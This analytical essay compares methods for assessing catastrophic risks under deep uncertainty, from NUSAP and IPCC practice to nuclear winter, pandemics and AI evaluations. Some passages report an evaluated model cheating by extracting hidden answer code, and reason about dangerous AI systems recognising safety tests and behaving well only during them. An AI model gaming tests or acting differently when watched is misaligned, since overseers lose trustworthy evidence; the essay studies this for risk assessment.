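NUSAP, which Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed in 1990, is a more detailed alternative to a single confidence level. The name stands for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The first three are the ordinary parts of an estimate, such as 51 cm of sea-level rise with a 95th percentile of 178 cm. The assessment is a judgement of how reliable the estimate is, and the pedigree describes how it was produced.

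Analysts usually score pedigree from 0 to 4 on each of several criteria. Common criteria are how closely the measured quantity matches the one of interest, how much direct evidence there is, how sound the method is, and whether anybody has checked the result independently. For evidence, for example, crude speculation scores 0, an educated guess scores 1, and a large sample of direct measurements scores 4. The scores below are illustrative.

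| Estimate | Match | Evidence | Method | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often asteroids over 1 km wide hit Earth | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Ice-sheet experts' median of 51 cm by 2100 at 5 °C | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Carlsmith's 40% for the difficulty of avoiding power-seeking AI | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Carlsmith's figure gets full marks for match, because he estimated exactly the quantity he needed, but almost none on the other three criteria. An average of the four scores would hide this. The scores are also judgements, and another analyst might change several by a point. This disagreement matters less than it would for a probability, because the scores only have to show which numbers are weak. Analysts can compare each number's pedigree with its influence on the result. They can leave a poorly supported input alone if it barely affects the total, but one that could double the total needs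 more research or a prominent warning.

### Reasoning transparency

Pedigree scores suit a model with a few dozen inputs better than a long written argument. For written arguments, Luke Muehlhauser, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote advice on what he calls reasoning transparency. His three main recommendations are that writers open with a summary linked to the details, show which considerations matter most to their conclusions, and say how confident they are in each major claim and what supports it.

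He distinguishes many kinds of support for a claim, including careful study of a paper the writer is qualified to judge, a skim of one outside their expertise, and a vague impression from conversations. In one of his reports, he introduced a claim about sleep measurement with "Supposedly (I haven't checked)". In another, he said his cost estimates came from vague memories of conversations and could be wrong by a factor of ten. Sentences like these tell readers how much weight to put on a claim, but few scientific papers contain them.

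Some of his examples concern confidence in a probability, which a single percentage cannot express. Open Philanthropy put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at no less than 10% "with moderate robustness" and no less than 1% "with high robustness". This meant its staff thought new arguments might push their estimate below 10% but were very unlikely to push it below 1%. David Roodman raised his estimate of the chance of a solar storm as large as the one in 1859 from 0.33% to 0.70% per decade, and the top of his 95% confidence interval from 4.0% to 11.6%. Publishing the old and new figures together shows that he had become more worried and less certain.

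Stating confidence and judgement openly takes time. Muehlhauser says that one charity review with 125 endnotes probably took more effort than would be worthwhile for most analysts, and he would reserve such effort for the claims that matter most. A candid writer can also be wrong, and saying that an estimate is a guess helps readers discount it but doesn't give them anything to check.

### RAND's assessment of six risks

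In 2022, the US Congress required the government to assess global catastrophic risks. The resulting report by the research organisation RAND, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), gives both the likelihood of each of six hazards and the quality of the evidence for each.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling |
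| Asteroids and comets | One about 3 km wide every 10 million years or so | A geological record and astronomical observations |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to above 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less predictable |
| Climate change | Less than 1% for warming above 4 °C | Robust temperature projections for the near term, weaker ones later |
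| Pandemics | No number | Strong evidence that natural pandemics will increase, little on accidents or engineered pathogens |
| Supervolcanoes | 0.0067% a year | Clear evidence that such eruptions occur, but an incomplete record |

Willis and colleagues also drew a chart that places examples of these hazards by quality of evidence and geographical reach. They describe the positions as qualitative interpretations. The summary does not define "high" or "low" quality, so a reader could not reproduce the placements. Still, the chart is useful because it splits hazards into parts, such as the local effects of a huge eruption and its effects on the global atmosphere.

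They then used the IPCC's confidence levels to rate how well researchers understand the steps from a hazard to collapse or extinction. They had medium confidence in the understanding of how people recover from a catastrophe, because there are historical cases. They had low confidence in the understanding of the steps that lead to catastrophe, collapse or extinction. They stress that low confidence means further research could easily change the current view, not that the probability is low.

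Every estimate needs its conditions stated. For example, the summary table gives neither a date nor an emissions pathway for its 4 °C estimate. Sarofim and colleagues' 95th percentile for warming in 2100 was 4.2 °C, which implies more than a 5% chance of passing 4 °C. Both estimates could be defensible under different assumptions, but readers cannot tell which assumptions produced the table's lower probability.

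### How AI developers and evaluators word their risks

AI companies publish a "system card" with each major model, describing its tests and risks. In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that the catastrophic risks from deploying Claude Opus 4.8 "remain low given our current mitigations". A month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 described the model as posing "very low alignment risk, though higher than for previous Sonnet models". Alignment risk is the danger that a model will act against its developers' or users' intentions. The earlier statement also covered chemical and biological weapons and automated AI research, so the change from "low" to "very low" does not mean that the danger fell.

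The summaries give no probability for either phrase. "Very low" could mean one in 100 or one in 100,000, and a risk could rise tenfold and still be called "very low". Anthropic does at least say the risk has risen. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi quotes the July rating for that model as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview".

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 bases its summary of the risk partly on a comparison with Fable 5, which the company had already rated as posing very low alignment risk. The company found no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. Comparisons save work when two models are similar. But if each new model is only slightly riskier than the last, after several comparisons the risk could be far above the level first assessed. The cards describe many tests, so readers can examine much of the evidence. The company that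 sells the model also judges its risk, and it does not state in its summaries whether any of its staff disagreed.

OpenAI used different wording in August 2026, when it said that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra model had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability. That statement could be true whether the probability was 2% or 90%, and it also depends on how much evidence OpenAI would need to rule the level out. The phrase is more useful as a reason for precautions, which OpenAI tightened at the time, than as an estimate. In September, OpenAI classified the model as critical.

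The evaluator METR (2026) was more open about a difficult measurement of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Suppose a model solves six of ten tasks without cheating, cheats on three and fails one. Its success rate is 60% if cheating counts as failure, 86% if the evaluator discards the three tasks, and 90% if cheating counts as success. METR published the time horizon under all three rules.

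| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the range the tasks measure reliably |

The choice of scoring rule changes the estimate at least 24-fold. Someone who saw only the first row would think the true value probably lay between 5 and 40 hours, because the confidence interval does not include uncertainty about which rule to use. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

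Readers can find the measurements and the reasons for distrusting them, but not a probability that the final judgement is wrong. The same was true of an earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in which METR gave a time horizon of 75 to 350 minutes but described the danger only as "low-risk".

METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says that it did not change any conclusions as a result, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. It adds that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less in tests, because they could have learned to avoid detection. Stating this beforehand makes it harder to interpret every possible result as reassuring.

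### False precision and hidden judgement

Willis and colleagues gave two reasons for not centring their assessment on probabilities. First, the evidence for many of the risks is so sparse that they would have little confidence in any probability, including one from structured elicitation. Second, the six hazards arise in such different ways that ranking them by probability would hide more than it revealed. For example, a table listing supervolcanoes at 0.0067% and AI at 5% would compare an estimate based on geology with a guess about AI.

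But an estimate without a number is still a judgement. In 1951, American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who had helped produce the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. They had all approved the phrase without noticing that they disagreed. Calling a risk "deeply uncertain" or "very low" can hide disagreement in the same way, and a critic cannot show that such an estimate was too high or too low.

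Assessors can address part of the objection by presenting their estimates carefully. The tournament's 2.13% estimate for an AI catastrophe can be rounded to "about 2%" without losing useful information. It also helps to rate the evidence separately and to give a range, as long as the assessor says what the range covers. An assessor who cannot defend even a wide range can often still give an upper limit.

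### A worked statement

Supervolcanoes can serve as an example of such a statement. A supereruption releases at least 10¹⁵ kg of magma, about 100 times as much as Mount Pinatubo did in 1991. Its sulphur could cool the planet and ruin harvests.

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Outcome | A supereruption kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Smaller eruptions do not count. |
| Period | The next 100 years |
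| Range | For the eruption, 0.2 to 1.9%, with a best estimate of 0.6%. For the catastrophe, from almost zero to 1.9%, with no best estimate. |
| Basis | For the eruption, a statistical analysis of the geological record that allows for missing eruptions. For the deaths, climate models and smaller eruptions, since no supereruption has occurred since people began farming. |
| Dissent | In 2004, Ben Mason and colleagues estimated much lower rates, equivalent to 0.01 to 0.2% per century. |
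| What would change it | Newly dated deposits could change the eruption rate. Better models of cooling, harvests and food trade could justify a narrower range for the catastrophe. |
| Who made it | Jonathan Rougier and colleagues (2018) estimated the eruption rate. The range for the catastrophe follows from the fact that it cannot be more probable than the eruption. |

Rougier and colleagues estimated one supereruption every 17,000 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5,200 to 48,000 years. Willis and colleagues give a similar figure of 15,000 years. At one every 17,000 years, there would have been about 2,900 in the last 50 million years, but geologists have identified only 47 in all. Erosion and burial have destroyed or hidden many deposits, and the rate may have varied, but the estimate still depends heavily on the correction for missing eruptions. Anyone who doubts that correction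 has a reason to prefer the lower rates.

The omission of a best estimate is also deliberate. Someone who thinks a supereruption would have a 10% chance of killing a tenth of humanity should put the risk at about 0.06% per century, while someone who thinks the chance is 50% should put it at 0.3%. They can agree on the eruption rate and disagree only about how deadly the resulting famine would be.

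## Making decisions when the tail is uncertain

A government has to decide how much food to store against a supereruption even if its advisers can only put the risk of mass famine between almost zero and 1.9% per century. Economists usually make such choices by comparing the expected loss a policy would prevent with its cost. In 2009, Weitzman argued that this method can fail for catastrophes because the result may depend mostly on a part of the tail that nobody has observed.

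### The dismal theorem

Weitzman's "dismal theorem" concerns how much consumption people should give up today in return for one guaranteed extra unit about two centuries from now. Consumption is measured after subtracting the damage from climate change.

An extra unit is worth more in a poor future than in a rich one. Economists often put its value at C^(−η), where C is future consumption as a multiple of today's and η measures aversion to risk. With η at 2, a common choice, an extra unit is worth four times as much if consumption has halved, and 100 times as much if it has fallen by 90%. Leaving aside any discount for time, people should give up the average of this value over all possible futures,

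E[C^(−η)] = E[e^(−ηY)], where Y = ln C.

Suppose that Y has a normal distribution. If researchers knew its spread exactly, the average would be finite. In practice, they estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, with few or no extreme cases. Once they allow for all the spreads that remain possible, the normal distribution becomes a Student's t distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but has a power-law tail.

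The average then depends on whether probabilities fall faster than the value of an extra unit rises. Suppose Y has a t distribution with a scale of 1 and ten degrees of freedom, which measure how much the data and prior knowledge reveal about the spread. Between Y = −20 and Y = −21, the density falls by only 41%, while the value of an extra unit rises 7.4-fold. The value also rises faster than the density falls at every later step, so the average is infinite. Under a normal distribution, the density would fall by a factor of about 800 million between −20 and −21. More data would thin the tail of the t distribution, but with any finite amount of data, the tail still follows a power law.

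At Y = −20, though, consumption is about one 500-millionth of today's, which nobody could live on. Weitzman therefore set a minimum level of consumption, derived from the value people place on avoiding the end of civilisation. His measure of that value, written here as V, is the rate at which people trade consumption against a risk of death. Studies of individuals suggest a V of about 100, so someone would want about 1% more consumption to accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. V is presumably much higher for civilisation as a whole, but nobody knows by how much. Under the theorem, the value of a guaranteed extra unit of consumption grows without limit as V increases without limit.

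If η is 2, Weitzman's formulas imply that people should be willing to give up a share qV/(1 + qV) of their consumption to remove a probability q of such a catastrophe.

| V | Share of consumption to remove a 0.5% risk | Share to remove a 0.05% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 83% |

Only the product of q and V matters, so a tenfold error in V distorts the result as much as a tenfold error in the probability q. Researchers can at least look for evidence about q, but V depends on the analyst's ethical judgement about what civilisation is worth.

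### Objections from Nordhaus and Pindyck

The economist William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objected that the theorem needs special assumptions, one of which is that losses become infinitely bad as consumption approaches zero. Under this assumption, people should pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid however small the probability that it would hit the Earth, even 1 in 10²⁰. But real societies accept tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

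The theorem also assumes an extraordinarily fat tail, in which the logarithm of consumption follows a power law. If consumption itself has a power-law tail, the average is finite unless the tail is very fat or people are very averse to risk. Nordhaus examined ten-year falls in output per person across 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Falls of more than 50% occurred in about 1% of country-years, and falls above 15% followed a power law with an exponent of about 4.2. Using a more cautious exponent of 3, he calculated that the average would be infinite only if η were at least 4, which he thought was higher than people's normal aversion to risk.

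This evidence is weaker than it looks. For falls of more than 70%, the exponent was only about 2.4, and the most extreme observations all came from Liberia. The falls were also national disasters, during which other countries could still send food, loans and aid. They therefore provide little evidence about a collapse that affects every country at once.

Nordhaus's most practical objection is that the theorem contains no policies. A threat can have an enormous expected loss without justifying any spending, if nothing people could do would prevent the worst outcomes. He describes a way to check how much the tail matters to a decision. A planner who wants to keep buildings away from an earthquake fault might first consider only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance per year, and choose a distance of 100 m. The planner then repeats the analysis with cut-offs of 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the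 distance levels off, the planner can ignore the rest of the tail. If it keeps growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 m, there is no best distance.

Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, accepted that the tail might be fat but argued that an extra unit of consumption cannot be infinitely valuable, even to people close to starvation. He compared two distributions for warming, a thin-tailed exponential and a fat-tailed Pareto, each with about a 10% chance of exceeding 4.5 °C. In his simple model, T degrees of warming reduce consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its original level, so 10 °C reduces consumption by 91%. The table uses his formulas, with η = 2, to calculate the average value of an extra unit of consumption if that value stops rising beyond a chosen temperature.

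| Value stops rising at | Average, exponential | Average, Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10 °C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20 °C | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| Never | 13 | Infinite |

If the value stops rising below about 10 °C, the thin-tailed distribution justifies more spending on prevention, because it makes moderate warming more likely. Pindyck concluded that a fat tail does not by itself show how much a government should do. A significant chance of a terrible outcome is a good reason to act whether the tail is fat or thin.

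### What survives of the theorem

In his 2011 reply, Weitzman called infinity "a side show" and argued that the real problem is that the answer depends on details nobody can check, such as where the value of consumption stops rising. Pindyck's own model supports this argument, since moving the temperature limit from 10 to 20 °C hardly changes the average under an exponential distribution but raises it by about 60% under a Pareto distribution.

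The assumed damage matters even more. Nordhaus's climate-economy model, which he did not design for such extreme warming, implies that 10 °C would reduce output by 19%, compared with 91% in Pindyck's model. With η at 2, an extra unit of consumption would be worth 1.5 times as much as today under Nordhaus's model and 121 times as much under Pindyck's. The economist Antony Millner shows that even if there is a limit to how bad things can get for each person, a catastrophe can still count as infinitely bad for society under some ways of combining individual welfare.

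These objections refute the infinite value, and climate change is a less clear example than it was in 2009 because the estimated chance of 10 °C of warming is now much lower. But Weitzman was right that a cost-benefit study can produce a precise answer that depends on an arbitrary limit. Analysts can check for this by varying the limit, the damages and the tail, then publishing how much the recommended policy changes.

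### Three policies and three answers

The decision rule can matter as much as the probabilities. Suppose a coastal city can build a low wall, a medium wall or a high barrier, and the sea may rise a little, moderately or a lot. The table gives invented losses in billions of pounds, including construction costs.

| Policy | Small rise (70%) | Moderate rise (25%) | Large rise (5%) | Expected loss | Worst loss | Greatest regret |
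|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 1 | 10 | 60 | 6.2 | 60 | 40 |
| Medium wall | 5 | 7 | 35 | 7.0 | 35 | 15 |
| High barrier | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 |

A policy's regret is its loss minus the lowest loss any of the policies would have brought in the same circumstances. After a large rise, a city loses 60 with the low wall and 20 with the barrier, so the low wall has a regret of 40.

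A city that minimises its expected loss builds the low wall. One that minimises its worst loss builds the high barrier, and one that minimises its greatest regret builds the medium wall. Neither of the last two rules uses the probabilities.

A compromise is to use a set of probabilities. Suppose the city's experts agree on a 25% chance of a moderate rise, but their estimates for a large rise range from 2% to 20%. The city could calculate each policy's expected loss across that range and choose the policy whose highest expected loss is smallest. At 20%, the expected losses are about 15 for the low wall, 11.5 for the medium wall and 20 for the barrier, so the city would build the medium wall. With a range of 2% to 6% it would build the low wall, and with a range of 2% to 60% it would build the barrier.

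Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out the theory behind this rule in 1989. It suits probability intervals like those that Kriegler and colleagues collected on tipping points, but it leads to more cautious choices as the intervals widen. When the upper limits are close to 100%, as many in that survey were, the rule is almost the same as planning for the worst case.

### Robust decision making

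In robust decision making, analysts start with the policies and work back to the assumptions. They run each policy through a model hundreds or thousands of times with different combinations of assumptions, then look for what the failures have in common. They can then redesign the policy to cope better with those conditions and test it again.

For the city, the low wall has a smaller expected loss than the medium wall only if the chance of a large rise is below about 7.8%. The experts then only have to agree on whether the probability is above or below 7.8%. If they can't, engineers can look for a design that does reasonably well in either case.

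*The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* contrasts methods for deep uncertainty with "predict-then-act" analysis, in which advisers agree on a forecast and then derive the best policy from it. Needing to agree on a forecast can encourage advisers to sound more confident than they are. The alternative is to seek agreement on what to do, which is often easier because people can support the same policy for different reasons. The US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states used one such method, robust decision making, to find ways of reducing the Colorado River basin's vulnerability. Costa Rica used it to evaluate its pledge under the Paris Agreement.

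The method takes a lot of computing and staff time, and it may leave officials with several defensible policies instead of one. Someone still has to decide what counts as failure and which futures to include. The method also can't reveal weaknesses that depend on processes missing from the model. If the model omits ice-cliff collapse, running it 10,000 times won't show how a sea wall would perform if ice cliffs collapsed.

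### Adaptive pathways

An adaptive pathway is a planned sequence of actions, with signals agreed in advance for moving from one to the next. The main calculation is when to begin the next step:

starting point = limit of the present defence − (rate of sea-level rise × time needed to build).

Suppose a city's sea wall can cope with 1 m of sea-level rise and would take 20 years to replace. If the sea rises by 1 cm a year, the city has to start work when the rise reaches 80 cm. At 2 cm a year, it has to start at 60 cm. The city needs an upper estimate of how fast the sea could rise over the next 20 years, but it doesn't need to know the sea level in 2100. That estimate is still a judgement about the tail, though a shorter-term one that new measurements can correct.

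London uses this approach. The Environment Agency's 2012 Thames Estuary 2100 plan sets out several possible routes, from raising existing walls to building a new barrier, which planners tested against the extreme H++ scenario. The agency monitors sea level and other indicators and reviews the plan regularly. In 2023, it brought forward the deadline for raising defences upstream of the Thames Barrier by 15 years, to 2050. It also set 2040 as the date for deciding how to protect London in the longer term.

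By waiting instead of immediately building for the planners' first extreme case, London avoided paying for 1.5 m of protection that they later decided it would not need this century. The Netherlands and New Zealand have also used adaptive pathways to manage flood risk.

To keep its options open, a city may have to reserve land for a barrier it never builds and pay for decades of monitoring. Later governments also have to act when the signal comes, and it may come late because records of the ice sheets are short.

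The approach works best when people can correct a mistake in time. A city can raise a wall later, but carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. Using published calculations, Weitzman estimated that if its concentration peaked at 800 parts per million and all emissions then stopped, it would still be about 650 after 100 years and 500 after 1,000 years, compared with 280 before industrialisation. A government that waited for clear signs of catastrophic warming before cutting emissions could therefore act far too late.

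### How the IPCC has used these methods

The IPCC doesn't choose policies, so it has used these ideas mainly in deciding what to report. Its definition of deep uncertainty also covers disagreement about how to value outcomes. Since 2001, it has published "burning embers" diagrams, in which coloured bars show how risks grow with warming. Each of five kinds of concern, including extreme weather and threats to unique ecosystems, has its own bar because no single measure can represent them all.

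The IPCC publishes a low-confidence range for sea level beside its main projection, which helps planners who want to test a design against extreme cases. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* finds that the IPCC has increasingly drawn on these methods, but not always explicitly or comprehensively. Most of the paper's authors have also written for the IPCC, and they would like it to use the methods more in its next assessment.

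### The limits of worst-case rules

The result of a worst-case rule depends on which cases the planners include. With the three original cases, the rule selects the high barrier. If officials drop the large rise as implausible, the worst losses become 10 for the low wall, 7 for the medium wall and 20 for the high barrier, so the rule selects the medium wall.

Suppose officials instead keep the large rise and add an even larger one that overtops all three defences. In that case, the losses are 100 for the low wall, 104 for the medium wall and 115 for the barrier, which costs the most to build. The rule now selects the low wall. Officials could therefore justify any of the three policies by changing the list of cases, without estimating how likely each case is.

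Minimising regret still selects the medium wall in the overtopping example, because all three policies do almost equally badly in the added case. But regret depends on which policies are available. Suppose an insurer enters the original three-case example with a contract that would leave the city with a loss of 25 after a small or moderate rise and 10 after a large one. The greatest regrets become 50 for the low wall, 25 for the medium wall, 19 for the barrier and 24 for the insurance. The offer would make the city switch from the medium wall to the barrier, even though it would not choose the insurance.

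Weitzman defended precaution by comparing it to fire insurance. He argued that if one adviser thinks the tail is fat and an equally credible one thinks it is thin, a government should lean towards the first, because mistaking a fat tail for a thin one does much more harm than the reverse. This argument is persuasive as long as the precaution is safe and affordable.

Some precautions could cause catastrophes of their own. Weitzman wanted governments to weigh the tails of proposed remedies too, such as the possibility that buried carbon dioxide might escape. Injecting sulphate particles into the stratosphere might cool the planet quickly and cheaply, but its side effects are largely unknown. If it cut the chance of a climate catastrophe from 1% to 0.2% but had a 0.5% chance of causing an equally bad disaster, the total risk would fall to about 0.7%. If its own risk were 1%, the total would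 rise to about 1.2%. A worst-case rule can't distinguish between these two cases, because a catastrophe could happen with or without the particles. The government would need at least rough probabilities, which the rule was meant to make unnecessary.

A country also has a limited budget for precaution. Pindyck imagines 12 possible catastrophes, each of which a country would pay 10% of its income to avoid if it were the only threat. Paying that much for all 12 would take 120% of the country's income, so it would have to decide which ones to spend less on. Knowing that each could be disastrous would not help it choose.

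## What climate methods offer for AI and other catastrophic risks

A government dividing a budget among possible catastrophes needs assessments it can compare. Climate change has the most thorough assessment methods, and some of them would suit other risks with little alteration. These methods work best for dangers that come from physical processes and worst for those that come from people who can read the assessment and change their plans.

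### Nuclear winter at a stated amount of soot

Climate methods apply most easily to nuclear winter, which is itself a change in climate. Cities burning after a nuclear war could send soot into the stratosphere, where it would dim the sun for years because there is no rain at that height to wash it out. Researchers assume a certain amount of soot, much as studies of climate impacts assume a certain level of warming, and calculate the cooling with ordinary climate models.

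In a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia and colleagues did this for six possible wars, five between India and Pakistan and one between the United States and Russia. They used the resulting weather to model crops, fisheries and livestock, then estimated how many people would have no food by the end of the second year if countries stopped trading it.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons used on cities | People without food |
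|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 926 million |
| 27 | 250, more powerful | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250, more powerful still | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 5.3 billion |

The world had about 7 billion people in 2010, the study's base year. If everyone without food died, deaths would pass the 2022 forecasting tournament's threshold of 10% of humanity somewhere between 5 and 16 million tonnes of soot, and the 25% threshold in *Climate Endgame* somewhere between 27 and 37 million tonnes.

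To turn these figures into a risk estimate, an assessor also needs the chance of each war and the amount of soot it would produce:

soot in the stratosphere = material burned × share that becomes soot × share that rises high enough.

In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires from a war with 100 nuclear weapons and found that too little soot would rise high enough to cause a nuclear winter. Alan Robock and other nuclear-winter researchers replied that the simulated area contained too little fuel. Physical evidence can narrow this disagreement, as it did for climate sensitivity. Smoke from the 2017 British Columbia wildfires, for example, rose into the stratosphere and stayed there for months, though there was far less of it than in any of the six modeled wars.

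There is no comparable evidence for the chance of war, and estimates of it still come from forecasters' judgement. The famine estimates also depend heavily on the assumption that trade stops, which is a guess about how governments would behave.

### AI at a stated level of capability

The equivalent for AI would be to assess the harm at a stated level of capability, regardless of when a system reaches it. The assessment would remain useful when forecasts of AI progress changed, as they do every few months.

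Suppose an AI agent can break into a realistic simulation of a regional electricity company's control network, without human help, in at least half of its attempts. This is no longer a remote possibility, since OpenAI has already classified its GPT-6 Astra model as "critical" for hacking. But as Touzet and colleagues put it, capability scores are inputs to a risk model, not its output. An assessor would need at least five estimates to work out the chance of a major blackout.

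| Estimate | Available evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a system has reached the level | Tests in simulated networks | Tests against defenders who fight back |
| Who can use it | Developers' access rules | How soon others will steal it or build their own |
| How often they would attack | Reports of past attacks | How often AI took part, which registers of software flaws seldom record |
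| How often an attack would cause a blackout | Past incidents and trials with volunteers | The effect of defenders using the same AI |
| How much harm would follow | Past blackouts | The effect of many attacks at once |

The next table uses invented figures to show how much the missing estimates matter. It assumes that attacks succeed or fail independently.

| Situation | Attacks per year | Chance that each causes a blackout | Chance of at least one blackout |
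|---|---|---|---|
| A few groups have the agent | 20 | 0.5% | 10% |
| Anyone can download it | 1,000 | 0.5% | 99% |
| Anyone can download it, but companies have repaired most flaws | 1,000 | 0.01% | 10% |

The capability is the same in all three rows. The harm from an AI capability depends on who has it and how well others have prepared, whereas four degrees of warming has much the same effect on a maize plant whoever emitted the carbon dioxide. An AI assessment would therefore have to state the level of capability, the kind of access and how long defenders have had to prepare, though it could still leave out the calendar date.

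AI also has no equivalent of global mean temperature. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) rates AI systems on nine abilities, from language to physical manipulation, and progress on them is uneven. In the OECD paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) list the length of task, in human working time, that AI could complete half the time. It was 741 minutes for science questions but only 1.8 minutes for using ordinary computer programs. Assessors would need a separate scale for each danger, because an increase in one ability could matter a lot for cyberattacks and hardly at all for biological weapons.

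### Engineered pandemics and attackers who adapt

Researchers can make a similar conditional calculation for a pandemic by fixing how easily the disease spreads. If each infected person initially infects R others and nobody changes their behaviour, the share of people who eventually catch the disease, z, satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−Rz).

When R is 2, about 80% of people catch the disease. It would kill 10% of humanity only if it killed at least one in eight of those infected. In reality, people would stay at home long before then, and governments would try to develop a vaccine. The formula also gives no information about whether anyone could make such a pathogen or would release it.

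An attacker can also respond to defences. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of causing a pandemic with one pathogen and a 20% chance with another. A government stockpiles a vaccine that cuts the first figure to 5%. If the attacker still uses the first pathogen, the risk falls by 25 percentage points. If the attacker switches to the second, it falls by only 10. Sea walls don't have this problem, because storms and sea levels don't change in response to them.

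AI misuse poses the same difficulty. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which reports on a workshop of 22 experts, notes that most current models represent one likely attack against fixed defences. Real attacks can last for weeks while both sides change tactics. Modellers could add these responses, or simulate attackers and defenders as separate agents, but each addition requires more estimates that nobody can make confidently. They could instead keep the models simple and replace them often, but participants worried that the field lacks the staff and money to do this.

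Adaptive attackers also limit how much assessors can publish. A detailed model of a cyberattack or an engineered pandemic could help somebody carry one out, whereas publishing a full climate model does not increase the risk it describes. The workshop's participants favoured publishing general findings and restricting sensitive details to trusted technical bodies. This is sensible, but outsiders could not then trace an estimate back to its evidence as fully as they can in an IPCC report.

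### Shared scenarios to 2030

Climate researchers use common emissions pathways so that a study of crops and a study of floods can describe the same future. Several organisations are trying to provide something similar for AI. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, cites the IPCC's socioeconomic pathways as one of the models for its scenarios.

The OECD's set has four scenarios for AI in 2030. In the lowest, progress stalls and AI is about as capable as it was in late 2025. In the highest, AI systems match or surpass people at cognitive tasks and can pursue broad goals on their own. Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities because they consider the evidence too weak to rule out any of the four.

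The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on these scenarios. Its executive summary says progress could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030, again without probabilities. The UK's Government Office for Science has its own five scenarios, which range from slower progress and less disruption than expected to a take-off, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). In *AI Scenarios 2030*, the office describes them as a shared baseline for government departments, not as predictions.

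To make their scenarios more concrete, Hobbs and colleagues extrapolated the length of software task that AI can complete. The table applies their assumptions to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 and which could complete 217-minute tasks half the time. The last column gives the date when AI would reach tasks of one working month, or about 167 hours.

| Scenario | Assumption about task length | One working month |
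|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | It doubles once more, to about 7 hours, and stops | Never |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | Early 2032 |
| Progress continues | It doubles every seven months | Late 2028 |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Early 2028 |

The main advantage of separating the capability from the date is that a study of the harm AI could do once it can complete month-long tasks would apply to the last three rows, whichever date proved right.

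Part of the OECD's scenario range was out of date within months, whereas RCP8.5 took more than a decade to become implausible as an emissions pathway. METR's standard estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026 was already 11.3 hours, well above the level at which progress was supposed to stall, although its confidence interval starts at 5 hours. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than Hobbs and colleagues assumed. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites a doubling time of four to seven months. With a four-month doubling time, AI would reach month-long tasks in mid-2027, earlier than in the OECD's fastest scenario.

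Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% figure "relatively arbitrary". Their most advanced scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling took 30% less time than the last, and in 2034 if each took 3% less. They were right not to present these dates as forecasts, but, as with emissions pathways, officials will supply their own probabilities if nobody publishes any. Several groups of forecasters could each weight the same four scenarios, which would show how much the groups disagree without changing the scenarios.

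The OECD's scenarios also describe AI's abilities but not the harms that could follow from them. They resemble emissions pathways, which researchers combine with climate models and impact studies to estimate floods and lost harvests. Comparable work to estimate harms from AI's abilities still has to be done.

### Separate lines of evidence

Combining independent evidence narrowed the estimated range for climate sensitivity. Assessors of AI risk have three broad kinds of evidence: tests, incident records and expert judgement. These are harder to combine because they depend on one another. Experts base their judgements largely on the same tests and incidents, so their agreement with the test results adds little.

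Tests can also share a fault. Suppose a safe AI system always passes a safety test, while a dangerous one passes only a third of the time. If a system passes three independent tests, the evidence favours safety by 27 to 1. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that a dangerous system recognises all the tests and behaves well during them. Its chance of passing all three rises from 3.7% to about 23%, and the evidence favours safety by only 4.4 to 1. Adding more tests of the same kind could never raise this above 5 to 1.

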